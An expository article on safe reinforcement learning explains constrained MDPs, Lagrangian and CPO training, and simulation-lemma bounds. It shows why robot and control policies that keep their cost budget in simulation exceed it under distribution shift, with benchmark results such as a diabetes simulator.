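# Constraint violations under distribution shift and sim-to-real transfer in safe reinforcement learning

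## What does it mean for a policy to satisfy a constraint?

In reinforcement learning, a machine acts and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, which represents some kind of harm (a collision, a speed above the limit, an overheated motor), and seeks the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping the cost within a budget. Engineers usually train the machine in one environment, most often a simulator, and use it in another. A robot that kept to its budget in training often exceeds it after the move, so meeting the budget in training does not establish that the robot is safe in general.

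### Reward, cost and budget

Suppose a wheeled robot carries parcels across a warehouse. Its state s consists of its position, heading and speed, and the positions of the shelves and people around it. Ten times a second, it takes an action a, which is a command to its motors. The dynamics p give the probability of each next state given the current state and action, so p includes the effects of the floor's grip, the load's weight and the motors' strength. A policy π is the rule, nowadays a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. The robot earns reward for progress towards the drop-off point and incurs a cost of 1 for every step in which it touches something.

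One run from start to finish is an episode. To score a policy, add up the rewards and the costs over an episode, with later steps counting for less: a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies whatever happens at step t by γ^t. (With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts as about 0.37 of a collision.) The starting state, the policy and the dynamics all involve chance, so the score is an average over episodes:

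J_C(π,p) = E[ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ]

J_R(π,p) is the same sum with rewards in place of costs. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is then the problem

maximize J_R(π,p) over policies π, subject to J_C(π,p) ≤ d

where d is the cost budget. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) A policy satisfies the constraint if its expected cost is at most d. If the expected cost is higher, that is a violation, and the excess J_C(π,p) − d is the overshoot.

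If the robot touches something at a constant rate, in a fraction q of its steps, then J_C = q/(1−γ), which is 100q for γ = 0.99. A budget of d = 1 therefore permits contact in one step out of a hundred, or about once every ten seconds. A policy with this contact rate satisfies the constraint, even though most warehouse managers would consider it unsafe.

Designers may set a limit on harm instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward for every collision, because the right penalty is hard to guess. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. The robot violated the constraint heavily with a penalty weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5. A limit lets the designer state how much harm is tolerable and leaves the weight to the algorithm.

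### An average, under one set of dynamics

The constraint limits an expectation, so individual episodes can still exceed the limit. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, show this with a two-action example. Going left earns one unit of reward, does one unit of damage and leaves the agent where it was; going right ends the episode. If expected damage must not exceed 5, the best policy that looks only at the current state goes left with probability 5/6 each time, which makes the expected damage exactly 5. But damage varies widely between episodes. A sixth of them end with none, a third do more than 5 units, and about one in seven does more than 10. If instead no episode may exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. Both policies average 5 units of reward and 5 of damage, but only the second keeps every episode within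 the limit. It has to count the damage so far, which a policy that sees only the current state cannot do.

Designers who need more than a limit on an average can use a different constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common versions, including limits on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, on the total cost of every episode, and on the cost of every step. The probability that a robot touches anything during an episode is never more than the expected number of steps it spends touching something, so an undiscounted budget of 0.05 guarantees a contact probability of at most 5%. A 5% limit on the probability does not guarantee that budget, because a robot that jams against a shelf for 200 steps in one episode out of twenty meets the limit with an expected cost of 10. *Towards Probabilistically Safe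 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a suitable cost function can imply a probabilistic constraint, but the two formulations are not equivalent. Expected cost remains the popular choice mostly because it has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so existing algorithms carry over. In a chemical plant with a maximum temperature, the example used in *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), an expected-cost constraint still allows the temperature to exceed the maximum, provided it does so rarely or briefly enough on average.

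The other limitation sits in the second argument of J_C(π,p), and it is easy to miss because most papers leave that argument out. Wachi and colleagues remark that the constraint often depends on the transition probabilities and then drop them from the notation for simplicity. Some recent work keeps them in, including *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which states both reward and cost under the true, unknown dynamics. The longer notation earns its keep here. "This policy satisfies its constraint" is an incomplete sentence until someone adds "under p". Wax the warehouse floor and the dynamics become some other p′. The expected cost J_C(π,p′) is then a different number, and J_C(π,p) ≤ d puts no ceiling on it by itself. (A robust CMDP, which has its own section below, demands the budget under every dynamics in a chosen set.)

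### How training enforces the budget

The more common method adds the constraint to the objective as a penalty. The algorithm maximizes J_R(π,p) − λ(J_C(π,p) − d), where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the reward needed to justify one unit of cost. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm estimates the expected cost and adds η(J_C(π,p) − d) to λ, where η is a small step size and λ cannot fall below zero. λ therefore rises while the expected cost is above the limit d and falls while it is below. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives a numerical example of a drone that serves a mobile network. At λ = 4, a risky move that raises expected reward by 5.2 and expected cost by 1.4 has a net value of −0.4, so the algorithm prefers a cautious move that raises them by 2.8 and 0.2, for a net value of 2.0. At λ = 1, it would prefer the risky move. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel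 (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain that the method responds late because λ accumulates past errors. It keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit, by which time λ is too high. The cost then drops too far, λ falls, and the cycle repeats. They reduced these swings by making λ also respond to the present error and its rate of change, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) continues that line of work. The original update rule is still in use. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies it to vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and verbal instructions into robot movements.

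Constrained policy optimization (CPO), introduced by Achiam and colleagues, limits each step instead. From episodes run with the current policy, it estimates how reward and cost would change if the policy changed slightly. It then picks the change with the highest predicted reward that keeps the predicted cost within d and the new policy within a small distance δ of the old one, measured by how far their action probabilities differ. If an earlier update has pushed the cost above d and no permitted step can bring it back, CPO takes a step that only reduces cost. Achiam and colleagues prove that in the idealized version of the update the expected cost after a step is at most d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1−γ)², where ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action. This bound is loose, since for δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 the added term is about 1,400 times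 ε. In practice CPO's cost stayed well below the bound, and in the simpler test environments it stayed almost exactly at the limit, while the multiplier method's cost swung above and below. This advantage may not be general, since Stooke and colleagues report a later comparison, on the Safety Gym suite of simulated tasks, in which simple multiplier methods did as well as CPO or better.

After training, the similarities between the two methods matter more than their differences. Both estimate J_C from episodes run under the training dynamics, and both produce a fixed policy. The multiplier is used only during training, so it doesn't increase if the robot starts hitting shelves on the waxed floor. A method that works well also leaves the expected cost right at d, with no safety margin, which is one of the reasons for violation discussed in the next section.

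### What can change after training

Distribution shift is the general name for any difference between the conditions of training and those of deployment. For the warehouse robot it could be any of these:

- Starting states. In training every run began in an open aisle; at the new site the robot starts in a crowded loading bay.
- Dynamics. The floor is slicker or the parcels are heavier, and the same braking command takes another half metre to stop the robot.
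- Observations. A smudged lens or a miscalibrated range sensor puts the shelf 20 centimetres further away than it is.
- The way cost arises. The new site counts driving through a marked pedestrian lane as a violation, and in training the lane was ordinary floor.
- Episode length. Many set-ups add up cost without discounting over a fixed number of steps, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. A robot in contact for 2% of its steps accumulates 4 units in 200 steps and 10 units in 500, so a budget of 5 holds for the short run and fails for the long one.
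- The budget. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose energy use must stay below its battery charge until it reaches a charging station. As the battery ages, d shrinks.

The last three, which general accounts of shift tend to leave out, can make a policy that satisfied the constraint violate it, even though the robot drives exactly as it did before. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five components that can change: starting states, observations, dynamics, the reward mechanism, and the implementation of the policy (for instance, when engineers compress the network to run at lower numerical precision on an onboard computer). That taxonomy covers reinforcement learning in general, where a problem may have no cost function or budget. Once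 training is over, a change in the reward has no effect on the expected cost of a fixed policy, whereas a change in the cost function affects it directly.

Two of their points apply directly to constraints. First, a shift is a change in the mechanism that produces the data, not in the data themselves. If obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, the data change at every step, but a shift occurs only if the rule changes. Second, robustness to one kind of change is no evidence of robustness to another, so a policy that copes with slippery floors may still fail when its camera lens is smudged.

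### Simulators and zero-shot transfer

The largest and most common shift is the move from a simulator to a real machine. People train policies in simulators because a policy has to collide with things to learn to avoid them, and simulated collisions break nothing. Simulation is also fast. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern simulators run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors, at a fraction of the cost of real data, and can repeat an experiment exactly, which real hardware cannot.

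The simulator's dynamics, p̂, only approximate the real dynamics, p*. Most simulators treat a robot's links as perfectly rigid and its joints as ideal, though real frames bend and real gears have play. They reduce contact to a few points with simplified friction. They rarely model the battery, so a real robot low on charge may have less torque for hard braking than it had in simulation. They leave out wear and heat, advance time in discrete steps whose errors add up, and replace people with figures that follow preset paths. Even a model with the right form needs values for mass, friction and inertia, some of which are hard to measure and drift with time. The sim-to-real gap is the sum of such differences in behaviour between the simulator and the real system.

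Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the sim-to-real gap from the performance gap, which is the absolute difference between a policy's return in simulation and in reality. A policy can transfer well across a large sim-to-real gap if it is insensitive to the differences between the two environments. An absolute difference is the wrong measure for cost, because it treats a drop in collisions from simulation to reality the same as a rise. A policy that satisfies its constraint in simulation violates it in reality only if its cost rises by more than the budget it had left.

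Zero-shot transfer means deployment in a new environment with no further training there. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) requires a policy trained with unlimited use of the simulator, and no use of the real system, to satisfy J_C(π,p*) ≤ d from its first real run. Training can check only J_C(π,p̂) ≤ d. The paper proves, under assumptions about how smoothly the cost varies between states, that the real cost is at most the simulated cost plus a term that grows with the mismatch between p̂ and p*. A policy that stays far enough under budget in simulation will therefore stay within budget in reality. The margin needed depends on the mismatch, which can't be measured without data from the real system.

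## Why does a policy that keeps its budget in training exceed it elsewhere?

Suppose a robot has 100 steps in which to cover as much ground as it can. In each step it can go fast, which earns a reward of 1 and carries a 5% chance of a slip, or slow, which earns 0.5 and never causes a slip. Each slip has a cost of 1, the budget for expected total cost is 2, and later steps count as much as earlier ones. Going fast all the time would earn 100, but its expected cost of 5 would exceed the budget. Each fast step adds 0.5 to the reward and 0.05 to the expected cost compared with a slow one, so the budget allows 40 fast steps. The best policy therefore goes fast 40 times and slow 60 times, earning 70 at an expected cost of exactly 2.

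Now suppose the chance of a slip on the real floor is 8%. The robot still goes fast 40 times and still earns a reward of 70, but its expected cost is 40 × 0.08 = 3.2, 60% over budget. The reward alone would not reveal the violation. If the simulator had used the 8% slip probability, training would have produced a policy with 25 fast steps and a reward of 62.5.

The simulator could also have been wrong in the other direction. If the real slip probability is 3%, the expected cost is 1.2 and nobody has a problem. But a policy with no budget left over violates its constraint after any increase in the slip probability, however small. If the designer's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, that happens half the time. (Training with a budget of 1.25 would have fixed this case, since it also leads to 25 fast steps. To pick 1.25, though, the designer would have to know about the 8%.)

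### Tempting policies

The robot uses its whole budget because using more of it earns more reward. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) generalize this in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations*. They call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy that satisfies the constraint. Every tempting policy must violate the constraint, since no policy that satisfies it can earn more than the best one that does. In the example, the policies that go fast 41 times or more are tempting. If a problem has no tempting policies, it is ordinary reinforcement learning, because the algorithm can maximize reward and ignore the constraint. Raising the robot's budget to 5 would remove all the tempting policies.

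Where tempting policies exist, the best permitted policy has an expected cost of exactly d, so the constraint is binding. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best permitted policy π has some budget left, and let π′ be a tempting policy. Before each episode, toss a biased coin that selects π′ with probability

α = (d − J_C(π,p)) / (J_C(π′,p) − J_C(π,p))

and follow the selected policy to the end of the episode. The expected cost of this mixture is exactly d, so it is permitted, and it earns more than π because it sometimes uses π′. So π wasn't the best permitted policy after all. For instance, let π go fast 20 times (reward 60, cost 1) and let π′ always go fast (reward 100, cost 5). Then α is 1/4, and the mixture earns 70 at a cost of 2.

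The argument applies only to expected cost, since a quarter of the mixture's episodes have an expected cost of 5 and the rest have an expected cost of 1. It also needs an enlarged class of policies, because the robot has to remember the result of the coin toss and an ordinary policy sees only the current state. Liu and colleagues remark that most environments don't need the enlargement, because the achievable pairs of reward and cost form a connected set, so some ordinary policy has an expected cost of exactly d. That alone doesn't show that this policy is the best one. But if the states and actions are finite and the policy may randomize freely, a classical result about CMDPs guarantees that for any mixture, some ordinary policy has the same expected discounted reward and cost. The guarantee doesn't cover a small neural network, or one that outputs a single action for each state, so such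 a policy may leave some of the budget unused.

Trained policies are only approximately optimal, so their expected cost may be slightly above or below the budget d. Still, a better optimizer tends to leave a smaller margin below d. Liu and colleagues studied sensor errors, but the same argument applies to any change that can raise the cost.

### How far apart can the two costs be?

The size of the violation depends on how much the policy's expected cost changes between the simulator's dynamics, p̂, and the real dynamics, p\*. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) gives a bound on this change based on the "simulation lemma", a 2002 result about learning with an imperfect model.

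Let V(s) be the expected discounted cost from state s onwards when the policy runs under the real dynamics. Imagine an episode that starts in the simulator and switches to reality after t steps. Switching at once gives the real cost, and never switching gives the simulated cost, so the gap between them is the sum of the changes from delaying the switch by one step at a time. Each delay replaces one real transition with a simulated one. If the robot is in state s and takes action a, that replacement hides an expected future cost of

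δ(s,a) = Σ_s′ [p\*(s′|s,a) − p̂(s′|s,a)] V(s′)

Adding up the delays, with their discounts, gives an exact equation:

J_C(π,p\*) − J_C(π,p̂) = Σ_s [ρ\*(s) − ρ̂(s)] V(s) + (γ/(1−γ)) · E[δ(s,a)]

ρ\* and ρ̂ are the probabilities of the starting states in reality and in the simulator. The expectation E is over the states the policy visits and the actions it takes in the simulator, with less weight on later steps.

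To get a bound, let c_max be the highest possible cost of a single step. V(s) then lies between 0 and c_max/(1−γ), the cost of doing the worst possible thing forever. If the simulator puts a fraction ε of the probability on the wrong states, the average of V changes by at most ε times that maximum. Applying this to both terms gives

|J_C(π,p\*) − J_C(π,p̂)| ≤ (c_max/(1−γ)) · (ε_0 + γ·ε_T/(1−γ))

where ε_0 is the misplaced fraction for the starting state, and ε_T is the misplaced fraction for the next state, averaged over the states and actions the policy visits in the simulator. Both are total variation distances: half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The distance is 0 if the two sets agree and 1 if they have no outcome in common.

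With γ = 0.99, c_max = 1, identical starting states (ε_0 = 0) and a very accurate simulator (ε_T = 0.001), the bound permits 100 × 0.99 × 0.001 × 100 = 9.9 units of extra cost, out of a possible 100. The warehouse robot's budget was 1, which allowed contact in one step out of a hundred, so the extra cost could be almost ten times its budget. The factor 1/(1−γ) appears twice because there are effectively about 100 steps in which an error can occur, and each error can lead to about 100 steps of harm. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out this quadratic dependence on the horizon and notes that errors in the reward function are much less serious than errors in the dynamics.

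### When the bound is loose

The bound is an upper limit on the change in cost, and how close the actual change comes to it depends mostly on how long the harm lasts. Suppose that in each step the real robot has a 0.001 chance of an accident that the simulator leaves out. If the accident costs one unit and the robot then continues as before, the exact equation gives an extra cost of 99 × 0.001 = 0.099, a hundredth of the bound. If the accident instead traps the robot against a shelf permanently, at a cost of 1 per step, the extra cost is about 9.0.

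The wedged robot is the worst case. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove that no error of this size can do more damage. The older bound adds up the misplaced probability as though every step could misplace a fresh share, and over enough steps the shares come to more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr track the overlap between the two distributions over states instead. If the dynamics differ by at most e in total variation at every state, each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − e of the overlap, so at least (1 − e)^t remains after t steps. With identical starting states and cost functions, their limit on the gap is

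c_max · [1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−e))]

For γ = 0.99 and c_max = 1, the figures compare as follows.

| Error per step | Older bound | Tight bound of Lobel and Parr | Extra cost if each error costs 1 and has no after-effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 0.099 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 495 | 83.2 | 4.95 |

The older bound becomes useless at an error of around 1%, since the cost can't exceed 100 anyway. The improved bound hardly helps for very small errors, and it requires e to hold at every state, whereas Tangri and Calliess need only an average over the states the policy visits. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses the tightness result to argue for changing how engineers fit simulators instead of refining the analysis further.

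The bound also ignores the sign of the error. In the exact equation, δ(s,a) is positive if reality leads to higher-cost states than the simulator does, and negative if it leads to lower-cost ones. Errors of opposite sign can cancel, and an error that swaps one state for an equally safe one contributes nothing. Tangri and Calliess point out that the gap reduces the remaining budget only if the simulator underestimates cost. A crude simulator that exaggerates every danger may therefore be safer to train in than an accurate one that slightly understates them.

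### Measuring the error as a distance

A more basic problem for robots is that total variation ignores how far apart two outcomes are. Suppose the simulated robot always stops after exactly 1.00 metre and the real one after exactly 1.01. The two distributions don't overlap, so the total variation distance is 1, the same as if the real robot had hit a wall. If every step has an error like this, the bound allows 9,900 units of extra cost, although the maximum possible is 100.

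SPiDR, the method of As and colleagues, therefore uses the Wasserstein distance D_W, which is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. In the braking example it is one centimetre. Their Lemma 4.1, for a single simulator, is

J_C(π,p\*) ≤ J_C(π,p̂) + (γ·L_C/(1−γ)) · E[D_W(p̂,p\*)(s,a)]

with the expectation again over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator. (The full lemma averages the right-hand side over many simulators with different physical parameters.) L_C is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the expected future cost V can change as the state changes. The proof uses the same exact equation as before. It then limits δ(s,a) to L_C times the distance between the two predictions, because moving the robot by a small distance can change V only a little.

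If a metre's difference in position changes the expected future cost by at most 1, an error of one centimetre per step adds at most 99 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.99. That is still as large as the warehouse robot's whole budget, but a designer could act on it. However, a useful L_C may not exist. At the top of a staircase, a one-centimetre difference can determine whether the robot falls, so V may change too sharply there. The designer also can't compute L_C from the simulator alone, because L_C describes real-world costs.

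Either inequality gives the margin that a policy needs in simulation. With the total variation bound and an error of 0.001, guaranteeing a real budget of 1 would require a simulated cost below −8.9, which no policy has. The error would have to be about 0.0001 to leave any budget in simulation. Policies trained in less accurate simulators may still meet the real budget, but the bound can't guarantee it.

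As and colleagues also show that if a simulator has any error, however small, training without a margin can't guarantee that a policy will keep its budget in reality. In their example, an agent chooses one of two actions and then stays forever in either a state with reward 1 and cost 1 per step or a state with neither. In the simulator, the first action leads to the costly state with probability 1/2 + ε and the second with probability 1/2. In reality, both probabilities are higher by ε. The budget equals the simulated cost of the first action, so training selects that action because it earns more reward. In reality, it exceeds the budget for any ε above zero (up to the 1/4 that the example allows), and only the second action is safe.

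For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the budget is 50.49 and the real cost is 51.48, so the overshoot is 0.99, exactly what Lemma 4.1 gives. This is only 2% of the budget, and it shrinks with ε. Small model errors are enough to cause a violation, but a large violation requires large errors, a small budget, or harm that is hard to undo.

### Unfamiliar states

The policy's own behaviour can amplify a small error in the dynamics. Say the warehouse robot brakes a little late on a slippery floor and ends up closer to a shelf, and moving faster, than it ever was in training. The network still outputs an action, but training never penalized bad actions in that situation, so the action may well be bad. A bad action can then take the robot to an even less familiar state, where the same problem can recur. In the equation for the gap, V(s′) is high in such states because the policy handles them poorly, so any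 probability that the real dynamics shift to them adds more to the gap.

Lobel and Parr's overlap result limits how fast this drift can happen. With an error of 0.01 per step, it guarantees that the simulated and real state distributions still share at least about 37% of their probability after 100 steps. The true overlap could be much higher, because the guarantee doesn't account for the tendency of a robot that corrects its own course to return to familiar states.

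A simulator learned from recorded data is also less reliable in unfamiliar states. The *Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the simulation lemma for this case, with an extra term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. Training changes the policy, so it tends to increase that term.

Training can also steer the policy towards the simulator's mistakes. As and colleagues warn that a learned policy may often visit regions where the simulator underestimates the cost. This is to be expected, because an optimizer looks for the most reward per unit of simulated cost. Suppose the fast-or-slow robot can choose between two aisles. The real slip probability is 5% in both, but the simulator uses 3% in one and 7% in the other, so a check of its average accuracy would find nothing wrong. The best policy in the simulator does all its fast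 driving in the first aisle, where the budget of 2 allows 66 fast steps, but the real expected cost of those steps is 3.3.

### Rare costs

Training estimates the expected cost from batches of episodes, and a batch may miss rare, large costs. Suppose a robot jams against a shelf in one episode out of 1,000 and stays there for 500 steps, at a cost of 1 per step. The undiscounted expected cost is 0.5, well within a budget of 1. About nine out of ten batches of 100 episodes contain no jam, so the algorithm estimates a cost of zero. A batch with one jam gives an estimate of 5. Training also gives the network very few examples of how to avoid a jam or get out of one. If a heavier load then makes jams three times as likely, the expected cost rises to 1.5, but a trial of 100 episodes on the real robot would still show no jam about three-quarters of the time.

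Tangri and Calliess's work indicates how much data is needed to rule this out. Their safety test needs a number of episodes that grows with the variance of the cost divided by the square of the unspent budget. For the jamming robot under its original load, that ratio is about 1,000, and their formula gives an average of at least about 6,000 episodes for 95% confidence. That many episodes are easy to run in a simulator but very hard to run on a robot. A designer can therefore avoid the problem in simulation by testing the finished policy at length, though this doesn't help with the batches used during training. It is unclear how many of the violations seen in practice come from rare costs. The sampling arithmetic is certain, but the evidence that it matters for transfer is indirect.

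### A multiplier at zero

Training adjusts the Lagrange multiplier λ, its weight on cost, using only the cost in the training environment. In the original example, λ settles at 10, where a fast step is worth 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, the same as a slow one. But suppose the simulated floor is grippier and the slip probability is only 1.5%. Going fast all the time then has an expected cost of 1.5, which is within the budget of 2. The constraint doesn't bind, so λ falls to zero and the algorithm maximizes reward as if there were no constraint. On a real floor with a slip probability of 5%, the resulting policy has an expected cost of 5.

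The unused half unit of budget gives some protection, since the slip probability has to rise by a third before the policy violates its constraint. But nobody chose that margin, and at λ = 0 nothing in training preserves or widens it. If two routes earn the same reward, the algorithm does not favor the one that causes fewer slips. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), which concerns motion planning for self-driving cars, treats a multiplier of zero as a sign that a state is safe. That is reasonable for the dynamics used in training, but a zero multiplier does not show that the state is safe under other dynamics.

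For a fixed policy, the multiplier λ that exactly solves its side of the problem is zero if the expected cost is below the budget d and as large as the designer allows if it is above, as Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Ordinary training moves λ gradually, so the switch is less abrupt. Adding a quadratic term in λ, a common way to smooth the switch, still leaves the penalty at zero until the cost exceeds the budget. Yu and colleagues instead add a second estimate of the cost, which gives more weight to episodes with high reward, and apply a penalty once the sum of the two estimates exceeds d. If all episodes cost about the same, the penalty starts when the cost reaches roughly half the budget. They aimed to make training steadier and did not test whether the earlier penalty helps under changed dynamics.

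Even a positive multiplier can leave some states unsafe, because there is usually only one for the whole problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a single multiplier pools the risk over all states and can't guarantee safety in any particular one. Suppose 5% of training episodes start in a crowded loading bay, where the expected cost is 20, and the rest start in open aisles, where it is zero. The average is 1, which meets the budget exactly, so λ stops rising even though the policy is far over budget in the loading bay. At a new site where half the episodes start in the bay, the expected cost is 10. The bound from earlier allows an even larger rise of 45, since ε_0 is 0.45.

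## How is the failure measured, and how large is it?

In most tests of this failure, experimenters train a policy in a nominal environment until it stays within its cost budget. They then freeze the policy and run it in held-out environments that differ from the nominal one in a single parameter, such as floor friction or load mass. For each value of the parameter, they run enough episodes to estimate the reward J_R(π,p) and the cost J_C(π,p). They record the two separately because cost can rise while reward stays the same, as it did for the fast-or-slow robot.

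Changing one parameter at a time makes it clear which change caused a violation. But it does not test combinations of changes, and a real robot may well have a heavier load and worn tyres at the same time.

Papers need to report the nominal result alongside the held-out ones, because trained policies often exceed their cost budget even without a shift, and a reader who saw only the held-out costs would blame the shift for those violations. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained seven safe reinforcement learning methods on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty, and tested each policy in the environment it had trained in. Averaged over the levels, the worst method stayed within budget in 25% of the tasks and the best in 96%.

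### Four ways to summarize the costs

A test with ten held-out environments and five training runs produces fifty costs, which experimenters condense in several ways.

- The overshoot, max(0, J_C(π,p) − d), counts as zero wherever the policy keeps its budget, so when experimenters average it over environments, a cheap environment doesn't cancel an expensive one.
- The penalized return is J_R(π,p) − w × overshoot, where the experimenters choose the weight w.
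- The share in violation is the fraction of environments, or of training runs, in which the expected cost exceeds d.
- The worst-case cost is the highest J_C(π,p) in any held-out environment.

Here are two invented policies for a robot that carries loads, with a budget of 25.

| | Cost of policy A | Cost of policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kg load | 6 | 26 |
| 10 kg load | 10 | 26 |
| 15 kg load | 18 | 26 |
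| 20 kg load | 31 | 26 |
| 25 kg load | 55 | 26 |
| Average cost | 24 | 26 |
| Average overshoot | 7.2 | 1 |
| Share in violation | 40% | 100% |
| Worst-case cost | 55 | 26 |

Policy A's average cost is within budget and policy B's isn't, but with the heaviest load A's cost is more than twice the budget. A also has the smaller share in violation, while B has the smaller overshoot and the better worst case. A is therefore safer for a warehouse that never ships more than 15 kg, and B is safer for one that often ships 25 kg.

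All four averages and extremes also depend on the range tested. Adding a 30 kg load to the test makes A look worse again, though A hasn't changed. Summary figures from papers that test over different ranges therefore can't be compared, and a plot of cost against load is more useful than any of them.

The penalized return combines return and overshoot into one number, although the test was supposed to keep them separate. With w = 1,000, a policy with a return of 900 and an overshoot of 0.2 scores 700, the same as a policy with a return of 700 that stays within its budget.

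Results also vary between training runs, because each run depends on random numbers. Experimenters therefore repeat training with different starting values, called seeds. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds to measure this variation. Averaged over tasks, the 95% confidence interval of a final score was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20, because the first three runs happened to agree. A difference of 20% between two methods, measured with three seeds each, is therefore weak evidence. Comparing the same frozen policies before and after the shift is less affected by this variation, since a policy that trained badly does badly in both environments, but only if the experimenters compute the change for each seed before they average.

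### Fixed policies in changed dynamics

Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) give an early example of the standard test in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*. They knew of no earlier work on how a mismatch between training and test environments affects constraints. They simulated a cart that balances a pole, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps and could earn a reward of up to 1,000. They measured cost as an average per step, and the budget on one task was 0.115.

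Policies trained on ten tasks with a standard control algorithm and a Lagrange multiplier learned to do each task and met its constraint on average. Each policy was then frozen, and one property of the body, such as the length of the pole, was changed. As the property moved away from its original value, the return fell and the constraint overshoot rose. This happened for all three bodies and across many settings. The results are given as graphs without summary numbers, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

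In a second experiment in the same paper, policies from the same algorithm had an average return of 673 and an average overshoot of 0.18 across six tasks with nine or ten held-out settings each. With a different base algorithm, the figures were 599 and 0.19. Four of the six tasks had budgets of 0.1 or 0.115, so the average overshoot was probably larger than the budget. Mankowitz and colleagues picked the held-out settings by hand, as is common, and milder settings would have produced a smaller overshoot. A later section covers the robust algorithms the paper introduces to reduce it.

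One of their cases, a walking task, matches the zero multiplier described in the last section. The ordinary algorithm's multiplier quickly fell to zero in the nominal environment, but its policies satisfied the constraint poorly when the walker's thigh length changed. This is direct evidence, though from a single task, that a policy can violate its constraint after such a change even when the constraint did not bind in training.

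### Eight algorithms and new patients

People respond differently to the same dose of insulin, so a policy trained on one patient faces new dynamics with another. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) uses this variation to test eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms in a diabetes simulator. Every five minutes, the policy receives readings such as the glucose level, the insulin still active in the body and the time since the last meal. It then recommends an insulin dose and an amount of food. It can't observe the traits that make patients respond differently, such as insulin sensitivity.

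The benchmark covers three diabetes types (type 1 with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one) in children, adolescents and adults. For each of the nine combinations of type and age group, Kwon and colleagues trained a policy on one virtual patient. They then tested the frozen policies on nine unseen patients per diabetes type.

They report two clinical measures. Time in range is the percentage of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and the target is above 80%. The risk index is the average over time of 10·f(G)², where G is the glucose level and

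f(G) = 1.509 · [(ln G)^1.084 − 5.381]

The index is zero at about 112 mg/dL, reaches about 7.7 at either edge of the range, and rises steeply outside it. The target is an index below 5.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.27 | 5.88 |
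| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.70 | 6.40 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.34 | 19.97 |

(PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and RCPO use a Lagrange multiplier or a similar penalty. CPO and the other four correct or restrict updates in various ways.)

The seven algorithms other than PCPO met both targets on the training patients but, on average, missed both on the unseen ones. Time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, and a 10-point drop means 2.4 more hours a day with blood glucose too high or too low. The risk index rose by about half, from an average of 4.1 to 6.2. The method an algorithm used to enforce its constraint made little difference.

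Low risk in training didn't do much to prevent an increase on unseen patients either. CUP and FOCOPS had the lowest risk on the training patients, well below the target of 5, but the largest increases on the unseen ones. FOCOPS fell from second best of the seven algorithms to fifth.

PCPO kept the training patient's glucose in range barely a third of the time, and it did about equally badly on other patients. Its generalization gap, the difference between the two tests, is zero or even slightly favourable. Ranking by gap alone would put this worst algorithm first, because a policy that has learned almost nothing about the training patient is unlikely to do much worse on a different one.

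There are several reasons to read the size of the gap with care.

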